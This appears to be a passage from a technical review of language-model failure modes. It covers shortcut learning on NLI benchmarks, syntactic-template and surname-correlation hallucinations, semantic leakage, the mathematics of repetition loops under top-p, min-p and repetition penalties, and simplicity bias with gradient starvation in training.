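- For position, they added a phrase such as "and red is red" five times, at the start or end of one of the sentences.
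- For style, they used a program to rewrite the premise in biblical English.

None of these changes should affect the right answer. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4 and Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, first when they answered directly and then when prompted to reason step by step. The HANS rows cover only the items where the hypothesis doesn't follow.

| Test | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, step by step | Llama 2 13B, direct | Llama 2 13B, step by step |
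|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered MNLI | 85.6% | 81.3% | 54.3% | 56.3% |
| HANS, word overlap | 100% | 100% | 42.2% | 74.6% |
| HANS, subsequence | 73.5% | 61.3% | 6.0% | 56.8% |
| HANS, constituent | 80.0% | 94.0% | 0.8% | 41.7% |
| Negation | 54.3% | 58.3% | 54.6% | 49.2% |
| Position | 67.4% | 75.2% | 55.4% | 52.0% |
| Style | 70.0% | 69.3% | 53.8% | 48.8% |

GPT-4 got every word-overlap item right, while BERT had scored 16% on that type. HANS had been public since 2019, so GPT-4 may have seen some of it in training, but that wouldn't explain why it did worse on the other two HANS sets. Llama 2 13B behaved much like BERT. It got 99.7% of the subsequence items right when the hypothesis followed from the premise and 6% when it didn't. Step-by-step reasoning helped Llama a great deal on HANS but not on the altered MNLI items. It lowered GPT-4's subsequence score by 12 points.

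Adding three solved examples to the prompt sometimes lowered scores. On items where the hypothesis shares words with the premise but doesn't follow from it, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 41% to 4%, while the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 40% to 75%. When the examples included written-out reasoning, the larger model scored 66% and the smaller one 35%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models pick up biases from the examples, which fits what Tang and colleagues found with planted triggers.

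GPT-4's 31-point drop on negation is harder to interpret. It also lost 18 points on the position test, where the added phrases contain no negation, so irrelevant text alone seems to cause some of the drop. Two of the six phrases in the negation test, "and nothing comes from nothing" and "and history never change", also aren't plainly true by definition. A careful reader could refuse to say that a premise about a hotel implies that history never changes. This would matter only for items whose right answer is "entailment", about a third of the set, so it could account for at most 11 points. Neither problem explains why GPT-4 also answered "contradiction" more often, as a model would if it linked negative words with that label. A negation shortcut probably contributed to the drop, but 31 points likely overstates its effect.

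### Grammar tied to a subject area

A shortcut can also depend on how a sentence is built. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" have the same template in the paper's analysis. If a model answers "France" to both, it may have learned to answer with a country whenever a sentence has this template and includes a city.

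Training data can teach this if some templates are concentrated in one subject area, or domain. Shaib and colleagues call a template $t$ spuriously predictive in a domain $d$ when

$$P(t \mid d) \gg P(t)$$

that is, when the template is much more common in that domain than in the data as a whole.

To test whether models learn such links, the researchers built a dataset with links they controlled. They took facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or what someone's occupation is, and gave each type of fact its own template. They kept the wording vague so that it didn't reveal which type of fact a sentence expressed. They trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 of these sentences and had the models fill in the final name in a sentence.

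The test varied the wording and domain of the sentences. The wording was the same as in training, used synonyms or antonyms, consisted of random words with the same parts of speech, or expressed the same meaning with different grammar. To vary the domain, each fact appeared once with its own template and once with a template from another type of fact, such as a sentence about a country built like the training sentences about genres. The results for the instruction-tuned model with 13 billion parameters were as follows.

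| Wording | Example from the country template | Accuracy, own template | Accuracy, another domain's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 93% | 56% |
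| Random words | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 13% | 24% |
| Different grammar | "One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between" | 84% | 50% |

The researchers trained six models, at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, with and without instruction tuning. When the wording matched training but the template came from another domain, accuracy fell by 51 points on average. Neither larger size nor instruction tuning removed the drop.

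These results clearly show that the models had come to depend on which template they saw. They are weaker evidence that grammar alone was responsible. If the sequence of parts of speech were enough, random words in the same order should have worked too, but the six models' accuracy on them was between 7% and 28%, even with the right template. The high score on antonyms is also less striking than it looks, because reversing several words can restore a sentence's original meaning. For example, to "lack a superficial detachment" is close to having a connection.

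The vague wording can also make a test sentence ambiguous. One sentence linked Catalonia to the missing answer with the phrase "with its corresponding", using the template for facts about what kind of thing an item is. The expected answer was Spain, but the model wrote "province". Nothing in the sentence indicates that the answer should be a country, and in training the template was the only sign of which type of fact to give, so the model was arguably using the information it had.

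Tests on existing models avoid this problem, since their prompts state the task. Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2, a collection of training tasks, each with a fixed set of prompt templates. One task is to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. They gave the model each tweet with every template. They counted the templates that produced a right answer as in-domain for that tweet and the rest as cross-domain, and left out tweets that the model got right with every template. Then they replaced words in the templates with synonyms and tested again.

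OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with synonyms of in-domain templates and 48% with synonyms of cross-domain ones. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%, and GPT-4o mini from 100% to 44%. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both. Its score also barely changed on a language inference task (84% and 81%), which the researchers interpret as a sign that it had memorised the answers.

Sorting the templates by whether the model succeeded makes a gap likely from the start. A model may fail with an instruction because the instruction is badly phrased or unusual, and it will then tend to fail with a close synonym too. The gap would appear even if the model had never linked grammar to subject. Some of the groups may also have been very small. GPT-4o mini's four in-domain scores on the tweets (100%, 50%, 25% and 88%) are consistent with just eight prompts.

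Shaib and colleagues couldn't confirm that GPT-4o or Llama 4 was trained on FlanV2, so nobody knows whether these templates and tasks appeared together in the models' training data. They therefore call their results on both models speculative. They could check the training data only for OLMo-2. They also didn't test reasoning models or models trained to write out a chain of thought. Step-by-step prompting changed scores considerably in Yuan and colleagues' tests, raising some and lowering others, so the OLMo-2 results may not apply to those models.

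### How a shortcut produces a false statement

In all of these tests, the model picks a label or fills in a name. The same process can also cause hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, in ordinary prose. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of hallucination in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*.

The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city, and trained small models on texts describing half of these people. They linked surnames to attributes by giving each person the attribute assigned to their surname with an adjustable probability, $\rho$, and a random one otherwise. Real data contains similar patterns, such as the link between surnames ending in "-kov" and birthplaces in Russia.

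Suppose there are 100 possible cities, $\rho$ is 0.9, and someone asks for the birth city of a person the model has never read about. The city associated with the surname is right about 90% of the time, so the model gives it with high confidence. In the other 10% of cases, it gives the same city with the same confidence, because the name is its only evidence. If $\rho$ were 0, the model would have no reason to prefer any city, and its low confidence would show that it was guessing.

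Many methods for detecting hallucinations rely on signs of this kind. Wang and colleagues tested several that measure how spread out or unlikely the model's predictions are. They also tested one based on attention (how the network weighs earlier tokens) and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity. Some methods worked well when $\rho$ was 0, but their performance fell sharply as $\rho$ rose. The same happened when they taught the invented facts to SmolLM2-1.7B, a model already trained on ordinary text.

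As the correlation grew stronger, training the models to reply "I don't know" to questions about unknown people also became less effective. The models gave this reply less often when they should have, and their answers about known people became less accurate. Models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters all showed the decline. Since the researchers changed only the strength of the correlation, this is good evidence that the correlation caused the decline, at least in small models trained on artificial biographies.

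For larger models, the evidence is less direct. Wang and colleagues put factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark to GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models. They couldn't control what these models had learned, so they used Wikipedia to estimate the strength of each association, dividing the number of articles that mention both the entities in the question and those in the model's answer by the number that mention either. Where this overlap was higher, the models reported higher confidence and gave the same answer more consistently over ten attempts. In the two open models, most detectors did little better than chance in the group with the highest overlap.

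But high overlap doesn't necessarily mean that a model is using a shortcut. Two names often appear together because they are really connected, and a model that has read a lot about a subject has good reason to be more confident about it. The questions in the high-overlap group may also differ in other ways. The study's results are consistent with the idea that learned associations make false answers harder to detect in large models, but they don't show that those associations caused the answers. GPT-5, released in 2025, is the newest model in any of the tests described here, so none of them measures how much models released in 2026 rely on shortcuts.

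### Associations that leak from the prompt

GPT-4o completed the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call this semantic leakage, where a word in the prompt influences an unrelated part of the answer. In another prompt, a woman got cold feet when it was her turn to speak and stayed at home the next day because of an injury. GPT-4 wrote that she had hurt her ankle, apparently drawing on the literal meaning of "cold feet".

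Continuations like these have no right answer, so accuracy can't measure the problem. Gonen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts instead. The control prompt might be "His favorite food is", and the test prompt "He likes koalas. His favorite food is". They then checked which of the two continuations was closer in meaning to "koalas". Averaged over all pairs, this gives

$$\text{Leak-Rate} = 100\% \times \text{mean of} \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the test continuation is closer} \\ 0.5 & \text{if they are equally close} \\ 0 & \text{if the control continuation is closer} \end{cases}$$

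With no leakage, the two should win equally often, so the rate should be 50%. The researchers wrote 109 test prompts and ran them on 13 GPT and Llama models. The rate ranged from 61% to 86%, depending on the model and which of three automatic similarity measures they used. Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study judged the continuations of Llama 3 70B, and their rate was 67%, a little below the automatic rates for that model.

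If some answers always leak and the others are coin flips, GPT-4o's score of 77% on one of the measures corresponds to leakage in about 54% of its answers, not 77%. The prompts were written to provoke leakage, so even the 54% figure can't be applied to everyday requests.

Longer texts show the same tendency. When Gonen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a story about a child named Coral, it set the story by the sea and filled it with shells, crabs and dolphins. A request for a recipe to cook in a blue pan produced blueberry pancakes. A reader may find the story charming, but someone who wants to cook in a blue pan hasn't asked for blue food.

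These answers may not count as errors. In ordinary writing, people mention things for a reason, so someone who reads "He likes yellow" may well assume it matters for what comes next. Gonen and colleagues note the similarity to priming in psychology, where one word affects how people respond to the next. But they didn't ask people to complete the same prompts, so it's unclear how much of the leakage is specific to language models. The idiom is a better example of a failure, because few readers would connect "cold feet" with an injured ankle.

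Leakage was more common in the instruction-tuned Llama models than in their base versions, although the difference was not statistically significant for one of the five pairs. Gonen and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning rewards answers that seem specific and informative, and that an answer seems less generic when it picks up a detail from the prompt. If they are right, some of the training that makes models less bland also makes them more likely to use irrelevant details, but they haven't tested this. In most of the Llama models, leakage was highest under greedy decoding and fell as the temperature rose, while the GPT models showed no clear trend.

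## Theory: why a repetition loop keeps going

Xu and colleagues measured self-reinforcement, in which each repetition makes another more probable. A decoder can also make a probable token certain. A theory of loops therefore has to explain both which texts a model makes probable and what a decoder does with those probabilities.

### Likely text and typical text

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone flips it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and their combined probability is about 8%. About 97% of sets of 100 flips will have between 50 and 70 heads, and practically none will have 100.

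In information theory, an outcome with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of information, so heads carries 0.74 bits and tails 1.32. The coin's entropy is the average of these weighted by probability, which is 0.97 bits. A sequence is typical if its information per flip is close to the entropy. A run of 100 heads carries only 0.74 bits per flip, so it isn't typical, even though it is the most probable sequence of 100 flips.

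Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, use this coin to explain why the most probable text is often bad text. A decoder that searches for the most probable text looks for something like the 100 heads, which carries little information, so readers find it dull. They also suggest that a repeated phrase becomes more probable because it conveys less with every copy. But they define information content as negative log-probability, so this restates self-reinforcement without explaining why a model behaves this way.

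Plain sampling already produces typical sequences, yet many of them read badly, partly because the model is an imperfect copy of human language. Meister and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition, which applies to each token separately:

$$\left| -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - H_t \right| < \varepsilon$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution at that point, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. A text is locally typical if it meets the condition throughout. In human text from three writing tasks, the difference between a token's information content and the entropy clustered around zero.

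Their sampler keeps the tokens whose information content is closest to the entropy, adding tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold. In the soup example from the start, the entropy is 2.01 bits. "Cold" carries 1.74 bits, "good" 1.32 and "too" 2.74, so "cold" is closest. With a threshold of 0.2, the sampler would keep only "cold" and exclude "good", the most probable word. With a threshold of 0.8, it would keep the same three words as top-p.

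On stories written by a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, the sampler's repetition score was 0.30 or 0.31, depending on the threshold, compared with 0.28 for human stories. Top-p scored 0.35 at p = 0.9 and 0.30 at p = 0.95, so the sampler had an advantage over top-p only at p = 0.9.

Choosing locally typical tokens doesn't break an established loop either. If the model gives 0.99 to the token that continues the loop and 0.01 to a single rival, the entropy is 0.08 bits. The loop token carries 0.01 bits of information and the rival 6.6, so the loop token is closer to the entropy and is the locally typical choice. The coin example explains why a search for probable text finds repetition, but sampling without a search can also get stuck in a loop.

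### Decoders that never end a text

A decoder can produce endless text even when the model assigns it zero probability. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* by analyzing the end token.

Suppose the end token has a probability of at least 0.01 at every step. Under plain sampling, the chance that the text has not ended after $t$ tokens is at most $0.99^t$, which is about 0.00004 after 1,000 tokens and approaches zero as $t$ grows. But if more probable tokens always hold at least 90% of the probability, top-p sampling at 0.9 excludes the end token at every step, and the text never ends.

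For the proof, Welleck and colleagues constructed a network that always ranks the end token last. Any decoder that drops at least the lowest-ranked token, as greedy decoding, beam search, top-k and top-p do, will run forever on this network. The theorem shows only that such a network exists, so they also tested trained networks.

They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. Under greedy decoding, 37.9% of its continuations were still running at 500 tokens, though some might have ended later. They also tested two kinds of small recurrent network with a limit of 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training sequence. Greedy decoding reached that limit in 12.4% of cases with one network and 1.5% with the other, while plain sampling never did. Top-p reached it in at most 0.13% of cases, even with p as low as 0.2, so in practice the problem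 mostly affected greedy decoding.

One remedy is to keep the end token available at every step, whatever its rank. This guarantees that the text will end, but it may still loop before it does. Another remedy is to build the network so that the probability of the end token rises at every step. In GPT-2, this cut the share of unfinished texts from 37.9% to zero but raised perplexity from 20.9 to 27.3.

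### A model that remembers one word

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, made loops mathematically manageable by assuming that the next word depends only on the current one. This drastic simplification makes the text a Markov chain.

A table $B$ then describes the whole model. Its entry $B_{ij}$ is the probability that word $j$ follows word $i$. Multiplying $B$ by itself $k$ times gives the probabilities for $k$ steps, and the diagonal of the result holds each word's chance of coming back to itself after $k$ words. A repetition needs two rounds of the same loop, so Fu and colleagues look at $2k$ steps and define the average repetition probability as

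$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The vocabulary has $n$ words, and $\zeta$ is the share of entries in $B$ above zero, so $\zeta n$ is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The formula divides by $(\zeta n)^k$ because the second round must follow the same path as the first, which is less likely when there are more possible paths.

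With greedy decoding, each word in this model has only one successor, so $\zeta n$ = 1 and the sum can become infinite. This is because a text with more words than the model's vocabulary must use some word twice, and from then on it must keep repeating everything that came between the two uses. A real language model can avoid this because its context is different the second time the word appears.

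Fu and colleagues then derived upper limits on $R$. One limit rises with a word's inflow, which is the sum of every other word's probability of being followed by it. "In" would have a high inflow if it is very likely to follow "involved", "resulted" and "interested". They conclude that high-inflow words cause repetition, and so that language itself is the cause. A higher upper limit doesn't prove that $R$ is higher, though, so this conclusion rests on their experiments. Translations with more high-inflow word pairs repeated more, and merging such pairs into single tokens reduced repetition.

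High-inflow words also tend to be common, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) examined the tokens that maps built from language models settle on. In 12 of the 13 models suitable for the comparison, at least one such token was in the top tenth for inflow. The pattern disappeared when the researchers compared each token with the 50 closest to it in frequency. This suggests that text tends toward common words, whether or not their inflow is unusual.

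Fu and colleagues extend their result to neural networks by treating the network at each step as the Markov chain plus small random errors. The errors must be independent, average zero and have a variance below $1/n$, where $n$ is the vocabulary size. With 10,000 tokens, that means a standard deviation below 0.01. Self-reinforcement breaks these conditions because it repeatedly raises the same probabilities. In a Markov chain, the tenth copy of a phrase is no more probable than the second. The chain can therefore explain how a text returns to an earlier word, but it underestimates how long a loop will last.

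### The survival of a loop

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, allow the next token to depend on the whole context. They ask how likely a loop is to continue once it has started.

Their method works because a loop has only one possible future for as long as it lasts. If a unit of $L$ tokens has already occurred $n$ times, the context at every point of the next copy is known in advance. A researcher can paste the copies together, run the model over them once, and read off the probability of each token that continues the loop. No sampling is necessary. If $s_{n,l}$ is the probability of the unit's $l$-th token after $n$ copies, once the decoder has made its changes, then the probability of one more complete copy is

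$$Q_n = \prod_{l=1}^{L} s_{n,l}$$

and the probability that a loop with $k$ copies goes on for at least $m$ more is

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ more copies}) = \prod_{j=k}^{k+m-1} Q_j$$

If a loop repeats a ten-token unit and the model gives each token a probability of 0.95 in every copy, the probability of one more copy under plain sampling is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The probability of twenty more copies is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.000035, and the loop lasts for only 1.5 further copies on average.

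Top-p sampling at 0.9 gives a completely different result with the same model. The loop token alone already covers 0.95 of the probability, which is more than 0.9, so top-p drops every other token and rescales 0.95 to 1. Twenty more copies now have a probability of 1²⁰⁰, or 1, and so do a million more. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. If $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the loop token, the conditions are as follows:

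- Top-p, with a threshold $p$ above 0.5, locks a position if $q \geq p$.
- Min-p, which keeps tokens with at least a fraction $\beta$ of the top token's probability, locks it if the strongest rival has less than $\beta q$.
- Greedy decoding locks it if the loop token ranks first.

Greedy decoding can therefore lock a token with a probability of only 0.3 if every rival has less. Min-p can lock at a lower probability than top-p if the rivals are many and weak. With $\beta$ = 0.1 and $q$ = 0.6, it drops any rival below 0.06, so it would drop all of forty rivals with 0.01 each. Light truncation makes locks rarer. With the top-p thresholds of 0.99 and 0.999 that Anthropic gave for its Claude models, the ten-token loop wouldn't lock at all.

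A loop is certain to run forever only if the loop token is the only one that can be sampled at every position. Suppose this is true at nine of the ten positions, but at the tenth the model gives 0.85 to the loop token and 0.06 to a rival. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps both, which raises the loop token's probability to 0.85/0.91, or about 0.93. The loop will eventually end, but it has a 26% chance of lasting for twenty more copies.

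The effect of temperature depends on whether the decoder applies it before or after top-p. Temperature can't unlock a position once top-p has left only one token. A low temperature applied before top-p makes locking easier. For example, with a temperature of 0.7 and top-p at 0.9, an original probability of 0.823 is always enough to lock a position.

### How many loops lock

Chen and Wang tested 150 units on each of eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The units were English and Chinese sentences and some hand-written dialogue, list items and code. They repeated each unit up to 200 times and counted it as locked if every position stayed locked through the last ten copies. No unit locked under plain sampling. The table's last column gives the average probability under top-p that a loop with three copies would survive to the end of the measurement.

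| Model | Locked, top-p 0.9 | Locked, min-p 0.1 | Locked, temperature 0.7 then top-p 0.9 | Survival from three copies, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 35% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 27% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 99% | 100% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, Qwen 7B | 88% | 91% | 95% | 0.1% |
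| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | 97% | 100% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 71% | 85% | 89% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95% | 96% | 96% | 0.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99% | 99% | 100% | 47% |

The lock rates are high because self-reinforcement eventually raises almost every token's probability above the threshold. Depending on the model, it took between 5 and 71 copies before half of the sentences had a probability of at least 0.9 at every position, and many loops would end before then. Gemma-2-9B locked 95% of the units, but a loop with three copies had only about a 1 in 800 chance of continuing to the end. The figure for Phi-4-mini isn't quite comparable with the others because its measurement stopped at 4,000 tokens.

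Loops can also run to the length limit without a lock. Chen and Wang asked two models for structured text such as tables, lists and JSON, with a limit of 3,000 tokens, and collected 360 outputs per model at each setting. With the developers' recommended settings, which include top-p, 59 outputs from Qwen3-4B and 54 from Llama-3.1-8B looped to the limit. With a temperature of 0.6 and no truncation, no position can lock, but the counts were still 53 and 40. Most of these loops would therefore have happened without locks, because the model gave the next token a probability close to 1.

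Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes this near-certainty with a formula from physics for particles that escape from a well. Suppose the loop token's raw score is higher than its strongest rival's by $\Delta$. At temperature $T$, the rival's probability is roughly $e^{-\Delta/T}$. Over $N$ tokens, an escape becomes likely once $N e^{-\Delta/T}$ is about 1, which means

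$$T \approx \frac{\Delta}{\ln N}$$

With a gap of 7, a loop would probably end within 1,000 tokens at a temperature of about 1.0, and within 10,000 tokens at about 0.76. Farid found that escapes from loops followed this law in GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open research models, and that the larger models needed a higher temperature to escape the same kind of loop.

The gap in those models widened as the loop went on and then levelled off. If it stays level, each copy has the same small chance of being the last, and plain sampling is certain to leave the loop eventually. If the gap keeps widening, the outcome depends on how fast. For example, if the chance of leaving at copy $n$ is $1/n$ from the second copy onward, the loop is certain to end, but if the chance is $1/n^2$, the loop has a 50% chance of never ending, even though it could end at any copy. In most of Chen and Wang's models, the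 preference for the loop was still rising slowly after 200 copies, so we can't tell from their data which case applies.

### Bounded and growing penalties

A repetition penalty can reopen a locked position by subtracting an amount $d$ from the loop token's raw score. If the penalty affects no other token, this lowers the loop token's log-odds, $\ln(q/(1-q))$, by exactly $d$. Top-p at 0.9 locks a position when these log-odds reach 2.2.

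A bounded penalty, which never exceeds some maximum $D$, only raises the log-odds at which a position locks from 2.2 to 2.2 + $D$. The corresponding probability rises from 0.9 to 0.961 with a maximum of 1, to 0.985 with 2, and to 0.9945 with 3. In the ten-token example, a penalty of 1 lowers the loop token's probability from 0.95 to about 0.875, so the model can choose another token. But if further copies raise the probability before the penalty to 0.97, the position locks again. After 200 copies, the median log-odds in the eleven models were between 6 and 18, far above what a penalty of 1 can offset.

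A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that has already appeared, so it is bounded. A frequency penalty multiplies that amount by the number of appearances, but it keeps growing with each copy only if it counts over the whole text. By default, llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, counts over the last 64 tokens. If a repeated ten-token unit uses a token once, that token can appear in the window at most seven times, so a frequency penalty of 0.5 stops growing at 3.5. A token with a probability of 0.997 before that penalty still has more than 0.9 after it, so top-p at 0.9 excludes every other token.

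The measurements are consistent with this. In ten of the eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 left 77% to 100% of the units locked, and a frequency penalty of 0.5 over 64 tokens left 56% to 99% locked. Gemma-2-2B was the exception, at 19% and 15%. A frequency penalty over the whole text left no unit locked at the end, although some locks formed as late as the 86th copy before the penalty grew large enough to break them.

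Growth alone doesn't guarantee an escape, because a frequency penalty also lowers the scores of rivals that have already appeared. Only tokens that are new to the text are sure to avoid it. If $r$ is the total probability that the model gives to these new tokens, Chen and Wang prove that under top-p the loop ends with certainty if, at some position in the unit,

$$d - \ln(q/r) \to \infty$$

In other words, the penalty must outgrow the model's preference for the loop over everything it hasn't yet written. Any penalty that grows without limit does this if $r$ stays above some fixed positive value. If $r$ shrinks towards zero as the loop goes on, the penalty has to grow faster than $\ln(1/r)$. For a frequency penalty, the proof also gives a number of copies after which no lock can occur. If $\ln(q/r)$ never exceeds 2.2 by more than 10, a penalty of 0.5 per copy prevents any lock after the 20th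 copy.

In practice, programs look back over a finite stretch of text, so every penalty has a ceiling. To break a loop, that ceiling must be higher than the excess of $\ln(q/r)$ over 2.2, which reached 37.6 in Qwen3-8B. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) presents DRY as a penalty on continuing a passage that has already occurred. The penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match, but a match can't extend across a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, so DRY also has a ceiling on text full of these characters.

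### How a loop begins

The survival product assumes that copies are already in place, so it can't give the probability that a text will begin to loop. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates entering a loop from staying in it. Halving the chance of entry halves the number of loops, whereas the chance of staying is multiplied in again at every token. A loop that continues with a probability of 0.99 per token has a 37% chance of lasting another 100 tokens, compared with 5% at a probability of 0.97.

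Lee and colleagues also tested how much a loop depends on the tokens that start it. They generated 1,000 texts with a Llama model, found where each loop began, replaced the first two tokens there with alternatives from the model's top two candidates, and let the model continue. Under greedy decoding, the share of repetitive texts fell from 26.6% to 10.8%. Under top-p sampling, it fell from 5.9% to 0.7%, but a new random draw might have avoided many of those loops without any replacement. The greedy result is better evidence because greedy decoding would have produced the same loops again without the replacement.

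More than half of the greedy loops thus depended on a choice between two plausible tokens. The experiment doesn't show why the model gave a higher probability to the one that led into the loop. For reasoning models, Pipis and colleagues attribute this to errors in what the model learned in training.

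## Theory: why training favours the easy rule

The training loss falls whenever the model gives the right answer a higher probability, regardless of which cue in the input it used. If a simple cue and a complicated one both predict the answer, the preference for the simple one comes from the way training proceeds, not from the loss itself.

### Simple and complicated cues

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour works for nearly every picture, failing only on polar bears. Shape would almost always work, but requires a more complicated rule.

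To measure simplicity exactly, the researchers built artificial data in which each input is a list of numbers and any one of the numbers can predict the label. For the simplest number, one cut-off separates the two classes. For the others, the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, so a rule needs four cut-offs. The researchers trained several kinds of network on this data, then scrambled part of the test inputs. Accuracy fell to chance when they scrambled the simple number, but didn't change when they scrambled all the banded numbers, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple number. The networks could have used the banded numbers, because they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was removed.

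The networks relied on the simple number even in another dataset where it was right only 95% of the time and each of the banded numbers was always right. They scored about 95% on new data. Shah and colleagues also proved that, for small networks and a reduced version of the first dataset, training puts almost all the weight on the simple number and leaves the weights for the banded one close to their starting values.

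This is good evidence about data where someone has decided beforehand what counts as simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that "feature" has no general definition, which is why such studies use partly artificial datasets. Word overlap looks simpler than grammar, but we can't count the cut-offs for either.

### How one cue starves another

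*Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains why a network may never get round to the second cue. Training changes the parameters in proportion to the gradient of the loss. For the loss that language models use, the gradient with respect to the raw score $z$ of the right answer is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = -(1 - p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to that answer. Suppose two cues both predict the answer, and the model learns one of them faster. At the start $p$ is 0.5, and each example pushes the parameters with a strength of 0.5. Once the faster cue has raised $p$ to 0.99, the strength is 0.01. The examples still contain the slower cue, but they now push the model towards it fifty times more weakly.

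The paper defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second. It proves that this happens when two features of unequal strength interact during learning. The proof covers tasks with two classes and very wide networks, whose output is almost a linear function of their parameters.

Frequency matters too. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the term "gradient starvation", found that common features slow the learning of rare ones. This may be what happened to BERT on MNLI, where far more training examples supported the word-overlap rule than contradicted it. Once BERT had learned the rule, the supporting examples would have contributed little to the gradient, leaving only the few exceptions to weaken it. McCoy and colleagues' counts of these examples fit this explanation, but they didn't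 measure gradients, so it is a guess.

Starvation isn't always harmful. As *Gradient Starvation* notes, if the dominant cue still holds after training, leaving out the weaker ones can prevent overfitting.

### The step that teacher forcing hides

Teacher forcing also adds easy cues, because the true preceding tokens can reveal the next one. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses a small planning task to show how this affects learning. Several paths lead out from a central node, like the arms of a star. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the central node and a goal at the end of one path. The model must write out the path to the goal.

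Suppose one path runs 7, 3, 12, 5, the other runs 7, 9, 1, 4, and the goal is 4. The first step is hard because two connections leave node 7, and to choose 9, the model has to work backwards from 4 to 1 to 9. Every later step is easy because only one connection leads on from each of 9 and 1.

In training, the model sees "7, 9" before it predicts 1, so it can look up the connection that starts at 9. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary signals from its trainer. The cheat works for every token after the first step, and more data doesn't prevent it.

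The easy rule also removes training signal that could have helped the model learn the first step. Read in reverse, the later tokens spell out the backward search needed for that step. But once the model can look these tokens up, it gives them probabilities close to 1, so they contribute almost no gradient. The model then has only the first step to learn from, and the loss on that step improves only if the whole backward search is right. If the search has four stages with five options each, only one of the 625 combinations works. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn from the first step alone grows exponentially with the number of stages.

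Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and a Mamba network, which is not a transformer, on 200,000 graphs until each model fitted the training data. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as if they had guessed the first step. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that they did no better than chance even with two paths. When given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The exceptions were graphs with many paths, which were hard to train on.

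Two changes to the training tested the explanation. The first replaced the answer in the model's input with dummy tokens, so the model couldn't look it up. Most of these models couldn't fit the training data, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned the whole path, including the first step. The second had the models write the path backwards from the goal, and even those trained from scratch could learn it. This shows that the networks can represent the solution, but writing backwards removes the hard step. The dummy tokens are therefore the better test of whether the cheat caused the failure, and they worked only in limited settings.

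The model fails on the star graph because it never learned the first step. This is different from failing because small errors add up. A model with a 1% chance of error per token has an 87% chance of at least one error in 200 tokens, but it may still have learned a good plan that a checking program could recover. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) connects the star graph failure with exposure bias, since the model must then continue from its own wrong choice.

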